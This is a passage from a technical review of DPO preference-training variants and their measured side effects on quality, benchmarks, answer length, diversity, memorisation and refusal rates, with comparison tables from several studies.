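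A comparison with C2-DPO supports the second reading. For two 300-token responses with the same typical token probability, N-DPO's penalty with λ = 0.1 is about 700 times weaker than C2-DPO's with λ = 0.0002. N-DPO's preference loss is also weaker, because it divides the log-ratios by length. With β = 1 for N-DPO and 0.1 for C2-DPO, N-DPO's penalty is still about 24 times weaker than C2-DPO's when each is measured relative to its own preference loss.

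There is less guidance for DPO-P. Im and colleagues list the settings they tried for DPO, SimPO and their own two methods, but none for DPO-P or the supervised term. The λ values in use, such as 5 and 2.5, belong to different formulas. A developer sweeping DPO-P should therefore vary the factor by which the penalty multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio, and calculate λ from it. That factor is 1 + λ or 1 + λ/β, depending on the formula.

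For any of these terms, a useful sweep includes a run with λ = 0 and otherwise identical settings, with the other weights spaced by factors of about three. If the best weight is at either end of the range, the range was too narrow. Changing β also alters the balance, so a developer who divides β by ten has to divide the supervised weight by ten to keep the same ratio. The final choice should be based on the quality of held-out samples, with the log-ratios and KL divergence as checks. Choosing the weight that makes preferred responses most probable would favour memorisation.

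### Options in training libraries

The supervised term is easy to add. *dpo trainer*, a guide to TRL's DPO trainer, shows how to combine losses by listing their names and weights. Its example weights the DPO loss at 0.8, a second preference loss at 0.2 and the supervised loss at 1.0. Swift, another training framework, accepts the same kind of list.

Swift also has an older option, rpo_alpha, which mixes a proportion of supervised loss into the DPO loss. EasyDeL has an option of the same name, which is off by default. EasyDeL expands RPO as "Relative Preference Optimization", a third meaning of the abbreviation.

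It is also unclear which loss rpo_alpha multiplies. A 2024 version of Hugging Face's documentation describes the combination as the supervised loss plus a weighted DPO loss, which suggests that rpo_alpha multiplies the DPO loss. Swift's description suggests that it multiplies the supervised loss. Under the first reading, a value of 0.03 would make the DPO loss a minor addition to supervised fine-tuning, so it is safest to check the code of the installed version before using the option.

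DPO-P and the logarithmic version of C2-DPO take only a few lines of code to add to a trainer that lacks them. Printing the added term separately on the first batch catches most mistakes. Both penalties should be zero then, because the trained model is still identical to the reference model.

### Use in released models

Developers began training large released models with supervised terms in 2024. Shi and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples, and say the term is meant to preserve the desired format and keep the log-probability of preferred responses from dropping.

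DPO-P has a better documented example in the Polish model Bielik 11B v2. Ociepa and colleagues tried DPO, KTO, SimPO and two other methods before adopting DPO-P. They set β to 0.05 and λ to 2.5, following earlier recommendations. They removed preference pairs whose responses had quality scores less than two points apart on a ten-point scale, then trained on the remaining 72,000 or so. That filter probably removed many pairs of near-identical responses, the kind DPO-P was designed for.

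The learning rate was 7 × 10^−7, and training ran for 3,800 batches of 64 pairs, or about 3.4 passes through the data. Repeated passes suit DPO-P because its penalty can correct a fall in a preferred response's probability only when that pair comes up again. The final model's weights were the average of three models from different phases of the DPO-P training, so log-ratios measured on any single checkpoint would not apply to it. A developer who merges checkpoints this way has to repeat the measurements on the merged model.

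Ociepa and colleagues ran WeightWatcher on each checkpoint. This tool uses statistics of a model's weights to look for over-trained and under-trained layers. It needs no data, so it takes little compute, but it cannot detect which responses have gained probability.

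## Side effects measured side by side

A term that keeps preferred responses probable can still make a model worse in other ways. The most useful evidence comes from training the same model with different losses. Im and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind, training Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback for one epoch. They used DPO alone, DPO with a supervised term, DPO-P, and their own N-DPO, which adds a length-normalised total-probability penalty. The next section covers refusal rates, the main safety measure.

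### Answer quality

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| | Mistral | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | 24.97 | 9.88 |
| DPO-P | 18.22 | 15.92 | 4.42 |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.11 | 4.12 | 2.69 |

N-DPO did best on all three models. DPO-P left Mistral and OLMo where they started and made Llama worse. The supervised term helped Mistral a little, but it pushed the other two models below their starting points. The standard errors are all about half a point or less, though they don't cover variation between training runs. (Im and colleagues describe N-DPO's gain over DPO on Llama as more than 20%. From the figures in the table, it is 15%.)

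The 4.12% for Llama is the most striking result and the least certain. Im and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate on AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the test with a GPT-3.5 model as the opponent. They give two AlpacaEval 1 scores for Llama with the supervised term, 76.43% in the main results and 93.52% in an appendix. A run that scored 93.52% would have beaten every other method on Llama, so by their own rule they should have tested that one. The 4.12% appears alongside the lower score and probably comes from a different, worse run. For Mistral and OLMo, the two scores are within a point of each other.

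#### How much tuning each method got

AlpacaEval 1 is a weak basis for choosing settings. It uses the same 805 prompts as AlpacaEval 2, so the final test isn't independent of the tuning. Mistral also scored between 91% and 95% on AlpacaEval 1 with every method, and the standard error at that level is almost a point, so some of the choices were probably due to chance.

The methods didn't get equal amounts of tuning either. The ranges in the paper's appendix allow 9 combinations of settings for DPO and 45 for N-DPO. On all three models, DPO's best β was the lowest value tried and N-DPO's best learning rate was the highest. Both methods might have improved with a wider search, so the gap between them is uncertain.

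The appendix lists no weights for DPO-P or the supervised term. This matters most for the supervised term, whose strength depends on λ, β and whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. DPO's best β for Llama was 0.01. If the supervised runs used that β and the common weight of 1, the supervised push on a 300-token response would start at two thirds of DPO's push with an averaged loss and 200 times DPO's push with a summed loss. Both are far above the 1% to 2% that worked best in the two tuned experiments from the previous section.

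#### Experiments where the supervised term helped

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found a clear benefit from adding the supervised term that Liu and colleagues derived to DPO. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with and without the term. The model trained with DPO alone beat the original Alpaca-7B in 65.9% of comparisons, and adding the term raised this to 70.6%. The term also raised the win rate against a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, from 62.3% to 66.6%.

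Both versions lost heavily to Dai and colleagues' own method, winning only 26.3% and 29.7% of comparisons. That method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new responses during training, and penalises tokens that the reward model's training data don't support. The choice between offline and online training therefore mattered much more here than the supervised term. The paper's hyperparameter tables don't cover the DPO runs, so the term's weight is unknown here too.

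Cho and colleagues found smaller effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the preferred responses and compared DPO, the supervised term, DPO-P and their own Bounded-DPO. Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with the average of its current and reference probabilities. That average is always at least half the reference probability, so the model cannot keep lowering the loss just by suppressing the rejected response. On a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least half of its starting probability.

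| | 0.5B model, IFEval | 7B model, IFEval | 0.5B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-P | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The IFEval figures average four ways of scoring whether the model followed checkable instructions. Before preference training, the smaller model scored 23.03.

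Bounded-DPO came first in every column, but these results can't establish a ranking. IFEval's 541 prompts give a standard error of roughly two points, which is larger than the whole range of scores for the 7B model. Cho and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and reported each method's best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. The table does show that neither the supervised term nor DPO-P did much harm. All four methods took about six hours and ten minutes to train on UltraFeedback.

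#### What explains the disagreement

Differences in the weight of the supervised term probably explain much of the disagreement over it. In both Liu and colleagues' work and the February 2026 sweep, tuning led to a very small weight, and length-controlled win rate rose slightly. Cho and colleagues used a weight of 1 with β = 0.1. By their analysis, the supervised term's push is then at least ten times as strong as DPO's, which is true if the supervised loss is summed over tokens. If the loss is averaged instead, the push would be only about 7% of DPO's for a 300-token response, which would better fit the mild effect on IFEval.

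The starting model also matters, because imitating the preferred responses helps only if they are better than the model's own answers. That was probably true for Alpaca-7B. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through extensive preference training, and the answers in UltraFeedback date from 2023 or earlier, so imitating them could easily make this model worse.

OLMo doesn't fit this explanation. As the weakest of Im and colleagues' three models, it should have had the most to learn. Its AlpacaEval 1 score rose from 58% to 67%, but its length-controlled win rate on the harder AlpacaEval 2 fell from 4.50% to 2.69%. Too large a weight could explain the drop, but nobody can check that without knowing the weight.

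The results for DPO-P are more consistent than they seem. It beat DPO only on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, by margins within the noise. In Im and colleagues' experiments, it lost most or all of DPO's improvement. A third comparison, covered under answer length below, found a result between these two.

### Separating the penalty from length normalisation

N-DPO's advantage over DPO could come from its penalty or from its length normalisation. The table compares N-DPO with Im and colleagues' version without the penalty (λ = 0), and compares SimPO with N-SimPO, which adds the penalty. The figures are percentage-point differences in length-controlled win rate.

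| Comparison | Mistral | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-DPO minus DPO | +1.82 | +3.25 | +0.92 |
| N-DPO minus N-DPO with λ = 0 | +1.89 | +0.91 | +0.68 |
| N-SimPO minus SimPO | −0.29 | −1.20 | +3.55 |

The first two rows come from different sets of results, so they are weak evidence of how much the penalty contributed to N-DPO's advantage. Together they suggest that it produced all of the advantage on Mistral but less than a third of it on Llama. N-DPO's own win rate differs between the two sets by 1.9 to 4.4 points, even though its AlpacaEval 1 scores are identical. Whatever caused this difference had a larger effect than the penalty. Only the differences within each set are very informative, and in the λ = 0 comparison they all slightly favour the penalty.

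The SimPO comparison is less favourable to the penalty. On Mistral, where SimPO and N-SimPO used the same β and learning rate, the penalty made no clear difference. On OLMo, N-SimPO gained a lot, but it also trained with three times the learning rate. Im and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes larger updates possible. They may be right, but separating the penalty's effect from the learning rate's would require a run of plain SimPO at the higher rate.

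Length normalisation doesn't reliably improve DPO either. *SimPO* (2024) reports that adding it to DPO gave a significant improvement in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. The normalisation could still account for much of N-DPO's gain on Llama, but a developer shouldn't expect the same gain on other data.

### General benchmarks

Im and colleagues also tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The table shows the change in average score.

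| | Mistral | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before preference training | 64.94 | 68.20 | 61.50 |
| DPO | −2.80 | −3.25 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | −0.98 | +3.04 | +0.72 |
| DPO-P | +0.81 | +1.38 | +1.28 |
| DPO with supervised term | +3.88 | +0.53 | −4.89 |

DPO lowered the average benchmark score on every model. All three remedies scored higher than DPO, except for the supervised term on OLMo. The standard errors of the individual benchmarks imply an error of about 0.4 points in each average, so the largest differences are not due to the choice of test questions.

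DPO-P was the only method that improved the average benchmark score on all three models, but its win rates suggest that it changed the models very little. On Llama, for example, six of the seven benchmark scores moved by about a point or less. A developer who mainly wants to avoid damage may be happy with such small changes, but could also get them by training less.

The supervised term improved Mistral's score on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 6.4 points, but lowered OLMo's on every one, by as much as 12.8 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. The reported design doesn't explain the opposite effects, since both models were trained on the same data for the same number of epochs. The supervised weight or learning rate may have differed, but neither was reported.

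With the supervised term, Llama kept its benchmark average, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 collapsed. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which evaluation software usually scores by checking which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so its scores can stay high even when its written answers are poor.

Some caution is needed with the MMLU figures because Im and colleagues seem to have evaluated two groups of methods differently. The standard errors are 0.28 or 0.29 for DPO-P and the supervised term, but 0.40 or 0.41 for the other methods. On Llama, MMLU accounts for most of DPO-P's average gain, which falls from 1.38 to 0.44 points without it. Leaving MMLU out doesn't change the order of the four methods on any model.

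### Ability to rank responses

A model trained with DPO can also rank responses by their log-ratios. Its reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Im and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the response's length and tested the models on UltraFeedback and on two datasets not used in training, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2.

| Model and method | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 |
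|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 80.73 | 55.12 | 66.15 |
| Mistral, DPO-P | 72.74 | 56.74 | 55.73 |
| Mistral, supervised term | 53.18 | 50.96 | 59.11 |
| Llama, DPO | 74.71 | 59.55 | 68.23 |
| Llama, N-DPO | 77.20 | 58.73 | 75.00 |
| Llama, DPO-P | 61.92 | 59.28 | 55.21 |
| Llama, supervised term | 37.67 | 46.86 | 32.03 |
| OLMo, DPO | 71.12 | 53.30 | 64.06 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | 73.26 | 54.63 | 64.32 |
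| OLMo, DPO-P | 67.01 | 54.90 | 55.99 |
| OLMo, supervised term | 59.14 | 51.91 | 66.15 |

(The table omits N-DPO on Mistral because the published entry repeats an AlpacaEval score. A separate table in the paper gives 83.3% on UltraFeedback for the λ that Im and colleagues chose, but its figures for the other two models are two to three points higher than those above.)

On UltraFeedback, DPO-P scored 4 to 13 points lower than DPO, and the supervised term scored 12 to 37 points lower. On HH-RLHF, DPO-P did about as well as DPO, while the supervised term did worse on all three models. On HelpSteer2, both did worse than DPO, except that the supervised term scored two points higher on OLMo, a gain too small to count. All the HelpSteer2 figures in the table are consistent with a sample of 384 pairs, which would make the standard error about 2.5 points.

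N-DPO has an advantage on this test because its loss uses the same length-normalised log-ratios, which could explain its small lead over DPO. DPO-P and the supervised term must have done worse than DPO for some other reason, since all three train on log-ratios for the whole response.

With the supervised term, Llama did much worse than guessing, so it had learned to score rejected responses above preferred ones. Supervised training may be responsible, because it tends to raise the probability of both responses in a pair, as Pang and colleagues found when they trained on preferred solutions alone. Text with low probability under the reference model has the most room to gain. If the rejected responses were initially less probable per token, they could gain more than the preferred ones and so receive higher scores. This explanation would also fit a supervised weight large enough to overwhelm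 DPO. With the small weight in the February 2026 sweep, a related measure of ranking barely changed.

Poor ranking matters most to a developer who plans to use the model's log-ratios to filter data or choose between answers. It matters less if the model only writes answers, but ranking accuracy well below 50% is a strong sign that the preference loss isn't working.

### Answer length

DPO often makes answers longer, and DPO-P reduces this effect somewhat. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. It reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and length-adjusted win rates on two other tests.

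| Model and test | Length before | Length, DPO | Length, DPO-P | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 790 | 1,347 | 1,238 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 1,157 | 1,614 | 1,512 | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 808 | 1,591 | 1,501 | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,093 | 1,379 | 1,355 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-2, Arena-Hard | 1,602 | 1,949 | 1,826 | 11.2% | 9.7% |
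| Llama-2, MT-Bench | 985 | 1,211 | 1,176 | 15.0% | 12.8% |

DPO-P's answers were shorter than DPO's on every test, but it prevented only 8% to 35% of the increase in length. Its win rate was lower than DPO's in five of the six comparisons. Both differences would follow if DPO-P simply moved the model less from its starting point.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, unlike Im and colleagues', DPO-P still improved a lot on the starting model, from 2.5% to 8.4% for Mistral on AlpacaEval 2. Yang and colleagues started from base models with only supervised fine-tuning, which had more room to improve than Im and colleagues' Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That explains part of the difference between the two studies, but not the result for OLMo, which also started from supervised fine-tuning and gained nothing from DPO-P.

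Im and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but they do report win rates with and without a correction for length. On OLMo, N-DPO beat DPO by 3.7 points in raw win rate but by only 0.9 points after the correction. Most of the raw gain therefore probably came from longer answers, so keeping preferred responses probable doesn't necessarily keep answers short.

### Diversity

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied this in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

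| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct models | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO in both lines, so adding a supervised term may not keep answers varied. But the data seem to matter more than the method. The Think models learned from two teacher models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mix. The Instruct line began its supervised stage from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. A supervised term might therefore remove less diversity if the preferred responses are varied. Karouzos and colleagues didn't compare different DPO losses, so this is only an inference.

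Some loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from eliminating wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, and 83% remained on IFEval. Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can also depend on how it is measured. In creative writing, the Think models' score for varied wording, based on counting distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

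#### When raters disagree

DPO would narrow a model's answers even without displacement. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people's preferences conflict, RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and 60% of raters prefer A. The formulas from the background section then give a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The optimal model multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1, so it gives A 98% of the probability.

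The supervised loss alone is lowest when A has 60% probability, because A is the preferred response in 60% of the pairs. Adding this loss to DPO, summed over tokens, lowers the best probability for A from 98% to 94% with λ = 0.01 and to 68% with λ = 0.1. DPO-P with λ = 5 keeps A at 50%, because any move away from the reference lowers the probability of a response that some raters preferred, and the penalty for this outweighs the gain on the other pairs.

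A supervised term can preserve a minority view that appears among the preferred responses, but it also suppresses answers that don't appear there. The benefit is limited in practice because most datasets have only one pair per prompt, so preserving the view depends on the model generalising across similar prompts.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also links this narrowing to overconfidence, since models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be confident whether or not they are right. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists poorer calibration among the side effects of preference training. But Shi and colleagues found that models with somewhat less probable preferred responses gave more varied answers, so a term that prevents all displacement may reduce variety somewhat.

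### Memorisation

Direct training on preference pairs can make a model memorise them. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), researchers trained Gemma models with IPO, the DPO variant with a fixed target margin. The 2-billion-parameter model memorised 18.2% of one preference dataset and the 7-billion-parameter model 19.5%. When the researchers instead used those examples to train a reward model, then trained a language model against it with reinforcement learning, the language model memorised 0.9% of them. Memorisation also depended heavily on the dataset, and with IPO it was only 0.6% on a second one.

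The loss in those IPO runs had no supervised term. Adding one would probably increase memorisation, since the supervised loss keeps falling until the model reproduces each preferred response with certainty. In an extreme case, Cho and colleagues trained models for 100 epochs on about 640 preference pairs. The supervised term pushed the preferred responses' probability towards 1, but when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The DPO model repeated one equation over and over, the DPO-P model wrote a fluent but wrong solution, and the Bounded-DPO model found both correct answers. This is a single prompt after far more epochs than usual, but it shows that a model can give its training responses high probability and still produce useless output elsewhere.

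Displacement may reduce memorisation, because a response that has lost probability is less likely to reappear word for word. *ParaPO* (2025) deliberately uses DPO to make exact copying less likely. In each pair, the rejected response is a passage the model memorised during pretraining, and the preferred response is a paraphrase of it. A term that keeps up the probability of preferred responses makes the model more likely to repeat any private or copyrighted text they contain.

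A model can memorise the text of a response or which response won. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measures the second kind of memorisation by comparing how often reward models rank a pair correctly when it was in their training data and when it wasn't. Large differences were rare because the models ranked most pairs correctly either way. This is reassuring about rankings, but it doesn't show whether models memorise text. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that attackers can sometimes tell whether particular preference data went into a DPO-trained model. Developers with sensitive data can check for copying by training models with and without the added term, giving each a prompt and the first few words of its preferred response, and comparing how often they complete the rest exactly.

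## Changing the data or the base loss instead

An added term changes how strongly training shifts the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but it keeps the DPO loss and can't turn a poor pair into a useful comparison. When the pairs cause the problem, changing the data, the base loss or the source of the responses may work better. The clearest evidence for this comes from safety training.

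### Pairs that contain two refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose the preferred response when both had the same label.

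Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For example, Llama refused twice, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

One epoch of DPO, or about 12 updates, cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The mechanism is similar to the one that raised "Yes" when "No" was preferred to "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of others like it, and that probability shifts to answers that comply.

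The reward model's rankings don't explain the drop in refusal rates, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. The exact shape of the DPO loss doesn't explain it either, since IPO also lowered refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases.

### Filtering the pairs

The researchers compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled responses from many other models, so that every pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, those whose two responses the model represents least similarly.

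| Training | Preferred log-probability, Gemma | Preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell by 26 and 41 points |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

The log-probability columns show the average change over training. The paper plots the refusal rates for the last three rows without printing their values.

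With filtered pairs (last row), the log-probability of preferred responses still fell a lot, and Gemma's drop was only about a quarter smaller than under plain DPO. Yet refusals became more common, probably because each preferred response is one wording of a refusal, and the probability it loses can go to other refusals. Someone monitoring only Δ_w would have rejected the filtered run and chosen the supervised term, which did less for safety.

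The comparison has two weaknesses. Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, and no run used a random subset of the same size. Training for fewer steps could therefore explain why the filtered runs avoided the collapse, though it wouldn't explain why refusals rose. The comparison also tested only three weights for the supervised term (0.01, 0.1 and 1), and Gemma did best with the highest, so a larger weight might have helped more.

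Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that, refusal rates fell again. This fits a rough count of the useful pairs, those with one refusal and one non-refusal. If Llama refused 74.4% of the time when it generated the responses, and more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals, fewer than 9% can have been useful. A subset larger than that must include pairs whose responses have the same label, which tended to have higher CHES scores.

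If a judge has already labelled the responses, dropping pairs with matching labels is simpler and should remove many of the same pairs as CHES. CHES is more useful when no such labels exist. But the paper tests filtering only in the refusal experiment, so the value of filtering for ordinary instruction data is unknown.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

If the data have to stay as they are, a developer can change the base loss. DPO-Shift, a method from 2025, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

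L = −log σ(β[Δ_w − κΔ_l])

With w for the weight that the sigmoid supplies, the preferred response's log-probability then changes at the rate

w × [‖G_w‖² − κ G_w · G_l]

With a smaller κ, the preferred response can therefore gain probability even when the gradients overlap more. Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any loss that weights the preferred response more heavily than the rejected one.

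The DPO-Shift paper reports a trade-off between the preferred response's probability and the reward margin. The earlier example, in which G_w has length 1, G_l has length 2 and their overlap is 1.6, shows why this trade-off occurs. The entries are rates of change divided by w.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (κ = 1) | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| DPO-Shift with κ = 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

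The preferred response now gains probability, but the margin grows only a third as fast. A developer who needs the model to rank responses well should keep κ close to 1.

#### Bounded-DPO

Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which Cho and colleagues compared with the supervised term and DPO-P, puts a mixture in place of the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λπ_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x)

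In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_w − log(λ exp Δ_l + 1 − λ)])

As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the second term in the bracket approaches log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 to the bracket, so any further increase has to come from raising the preferred response's probability.

The effect is large in the case where DPO-P failed, with Δ_w = −10, Δ_l = −100 and β = 0.1. DPO-P's loss there is 0.018, as if the model had learned the pair. BDPO's loss is 1.26, well above its starting value of 0.69, and it pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.072, compared with 0.011 for DPO-P.

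BDPO also weakens the downward push during training. As a share of the upward push, the downward push is

λπ_θ(y_l | x) / π_mix(y_l | x)

At the start this share equals λ, so BDPO with λ = 0.5 begins like DPO-Shift with κ = 0.5. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3, the share is below 5%. In a 300-token response, a fall of only 1% in each token's probability is enough. From then on, BDPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more probable.

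This makes BDPO a poor choice if the model needs to learn a lot from the rejected responses. It also doesn't protect unseen responses at its optimum. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 1, which leaves no probability for any other response.

### Replacing the KL penalty

DPO's loss contains a logarithm because the RLHF objective penalises drift with the KL divergence. Other penalties lead to other losses. An f-divergence is the sum over all responses of π_ref(y | x) f(t), where t is the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. For suitable functions f, repeating the DPO derivation gives

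L = −log σ(β[f′(t_w) − f′(t_l)])

where f′ is the derivative of f, and t_w and t_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses.

#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues use this freedom to penalize large increases in probability. Their penalty includes the chi-squared divergence, for which f(t) = ½(t − 1)². This divergence is computed from the average of π_θ/π_ref over the trained model's responses, which is the coverage coefficient from the discussion of the supervised term. The penalty is therefore large exactly when the model favours responses that the reference model rarely gave.

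Suppose training raises one response from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 125. If the response had started at one in a million, the KL divergence would be only 6.2, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 125,000.

The derivation requires f′ to go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so that the best model gives every response some probability. The chi-squared derivative, t − 1, only falls to −1. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL divergence, which gives f′(t) = t + log t. In code, this replaces one logarithm in the DPO loss.

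The method, called χPO, provably needs only enough data to cover the model it is compared with. The proof does not require the convexity condition that the supervised term's guarantee depends on, but it assumes that the reference model generated the preference pairs, which isn't true of most fixed datasets.

χPO does less against displacement. Its push on a response's log-probability is proportional to 1 + t. If both responses have fallen far below their starting probabilities, both values of t are near zero, the two pushes are almost equal, and the loss behaves like DPO. Its main effect is to stop responses from rising too far.

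#### SquaredPO and the resistance condition

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for a function f that prevents displacement. It extends the argument that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on responses in the data. Suppose f(t) is lowest at t = c, with c no greater than 1, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data. Under this objective, every response in the data then ends with at most c times its reference probability. For f(t) = t log t, c is 1/e, which gives the 37% bound described earlier.

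The paper calls f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or higher. It proves that this condition is necessary for avoiding the problem, but not that it is sufficient. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at 1, and its loss is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_w exp(−Δ_w) − Δ_l exp(−Δ_l)])

A serious weakness of the condition is that it depends on how one writes the divergence. Adding a(t − 1) to f moves the minimum of f, but leaves both the divergence and the loss unchanged for any number a. The divergence stays the same because t averages 1 under the reference model, and the loss stays the same because a appears in both derivatives and cancels.

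For example, t log t − t + 1 gives the KL divergence and the ordinary DPO loss. Its minimum is at t = 1, so DPO meets the condition. Conversely, (log t)²/2 + e(t − 1) gives the SquaredPO loss and has its minimum at t = 1/e, so SquaredPO fails the condition. The condition therefore can't show that one loss resists displacement better than another.

The next table gives the modified losses for the five end states of the earlier short example, where the pair starts with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The DPO loss is 0.223 in every row. All columns use β = 1 and κ = λ = 0.5.

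| End state | DPO-Shift | BDPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 0.535 | 0.754 | 0.159 | 0.0000002 |
| Strong supervised term | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.044 | 0.236 |
| DPO-P just satisfied | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| Sum fixed | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.065 | 0.104 |
| Product fixed | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.054 | 0.163 |

DPO-Shift, BDPO and χPO all assign the highest loss to the displaced model and the lowest to the model that has taken nearly all the probability from unseen responses, so they share the supervised term's bias. SquaredPO assigns the displaced model the lowest loss of the five, because exp(−Δ_l) grows rapidly as the rejected response's probability falls.

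#### What the SquaredPO experiments found

Despite this, SquaredPO reduced displacement in practice. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability overall under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

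The paper attributes this to a stronger pull back towards the reference model when a preferred response's probability falls. The early shrinking of SquaredPO's gradient is probably at least as important. With the paper's β of 0.01, and the preferred response near its starting probability, the gradient on a pair is almost zero once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by six units. DPO's weight at that point is still 97% of its initial value. SquaredPO also starts to push a preferred response down once its probability exceeds e times its starting value, which is a tiny change for a long response.

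GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained models with summaries from the original one. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

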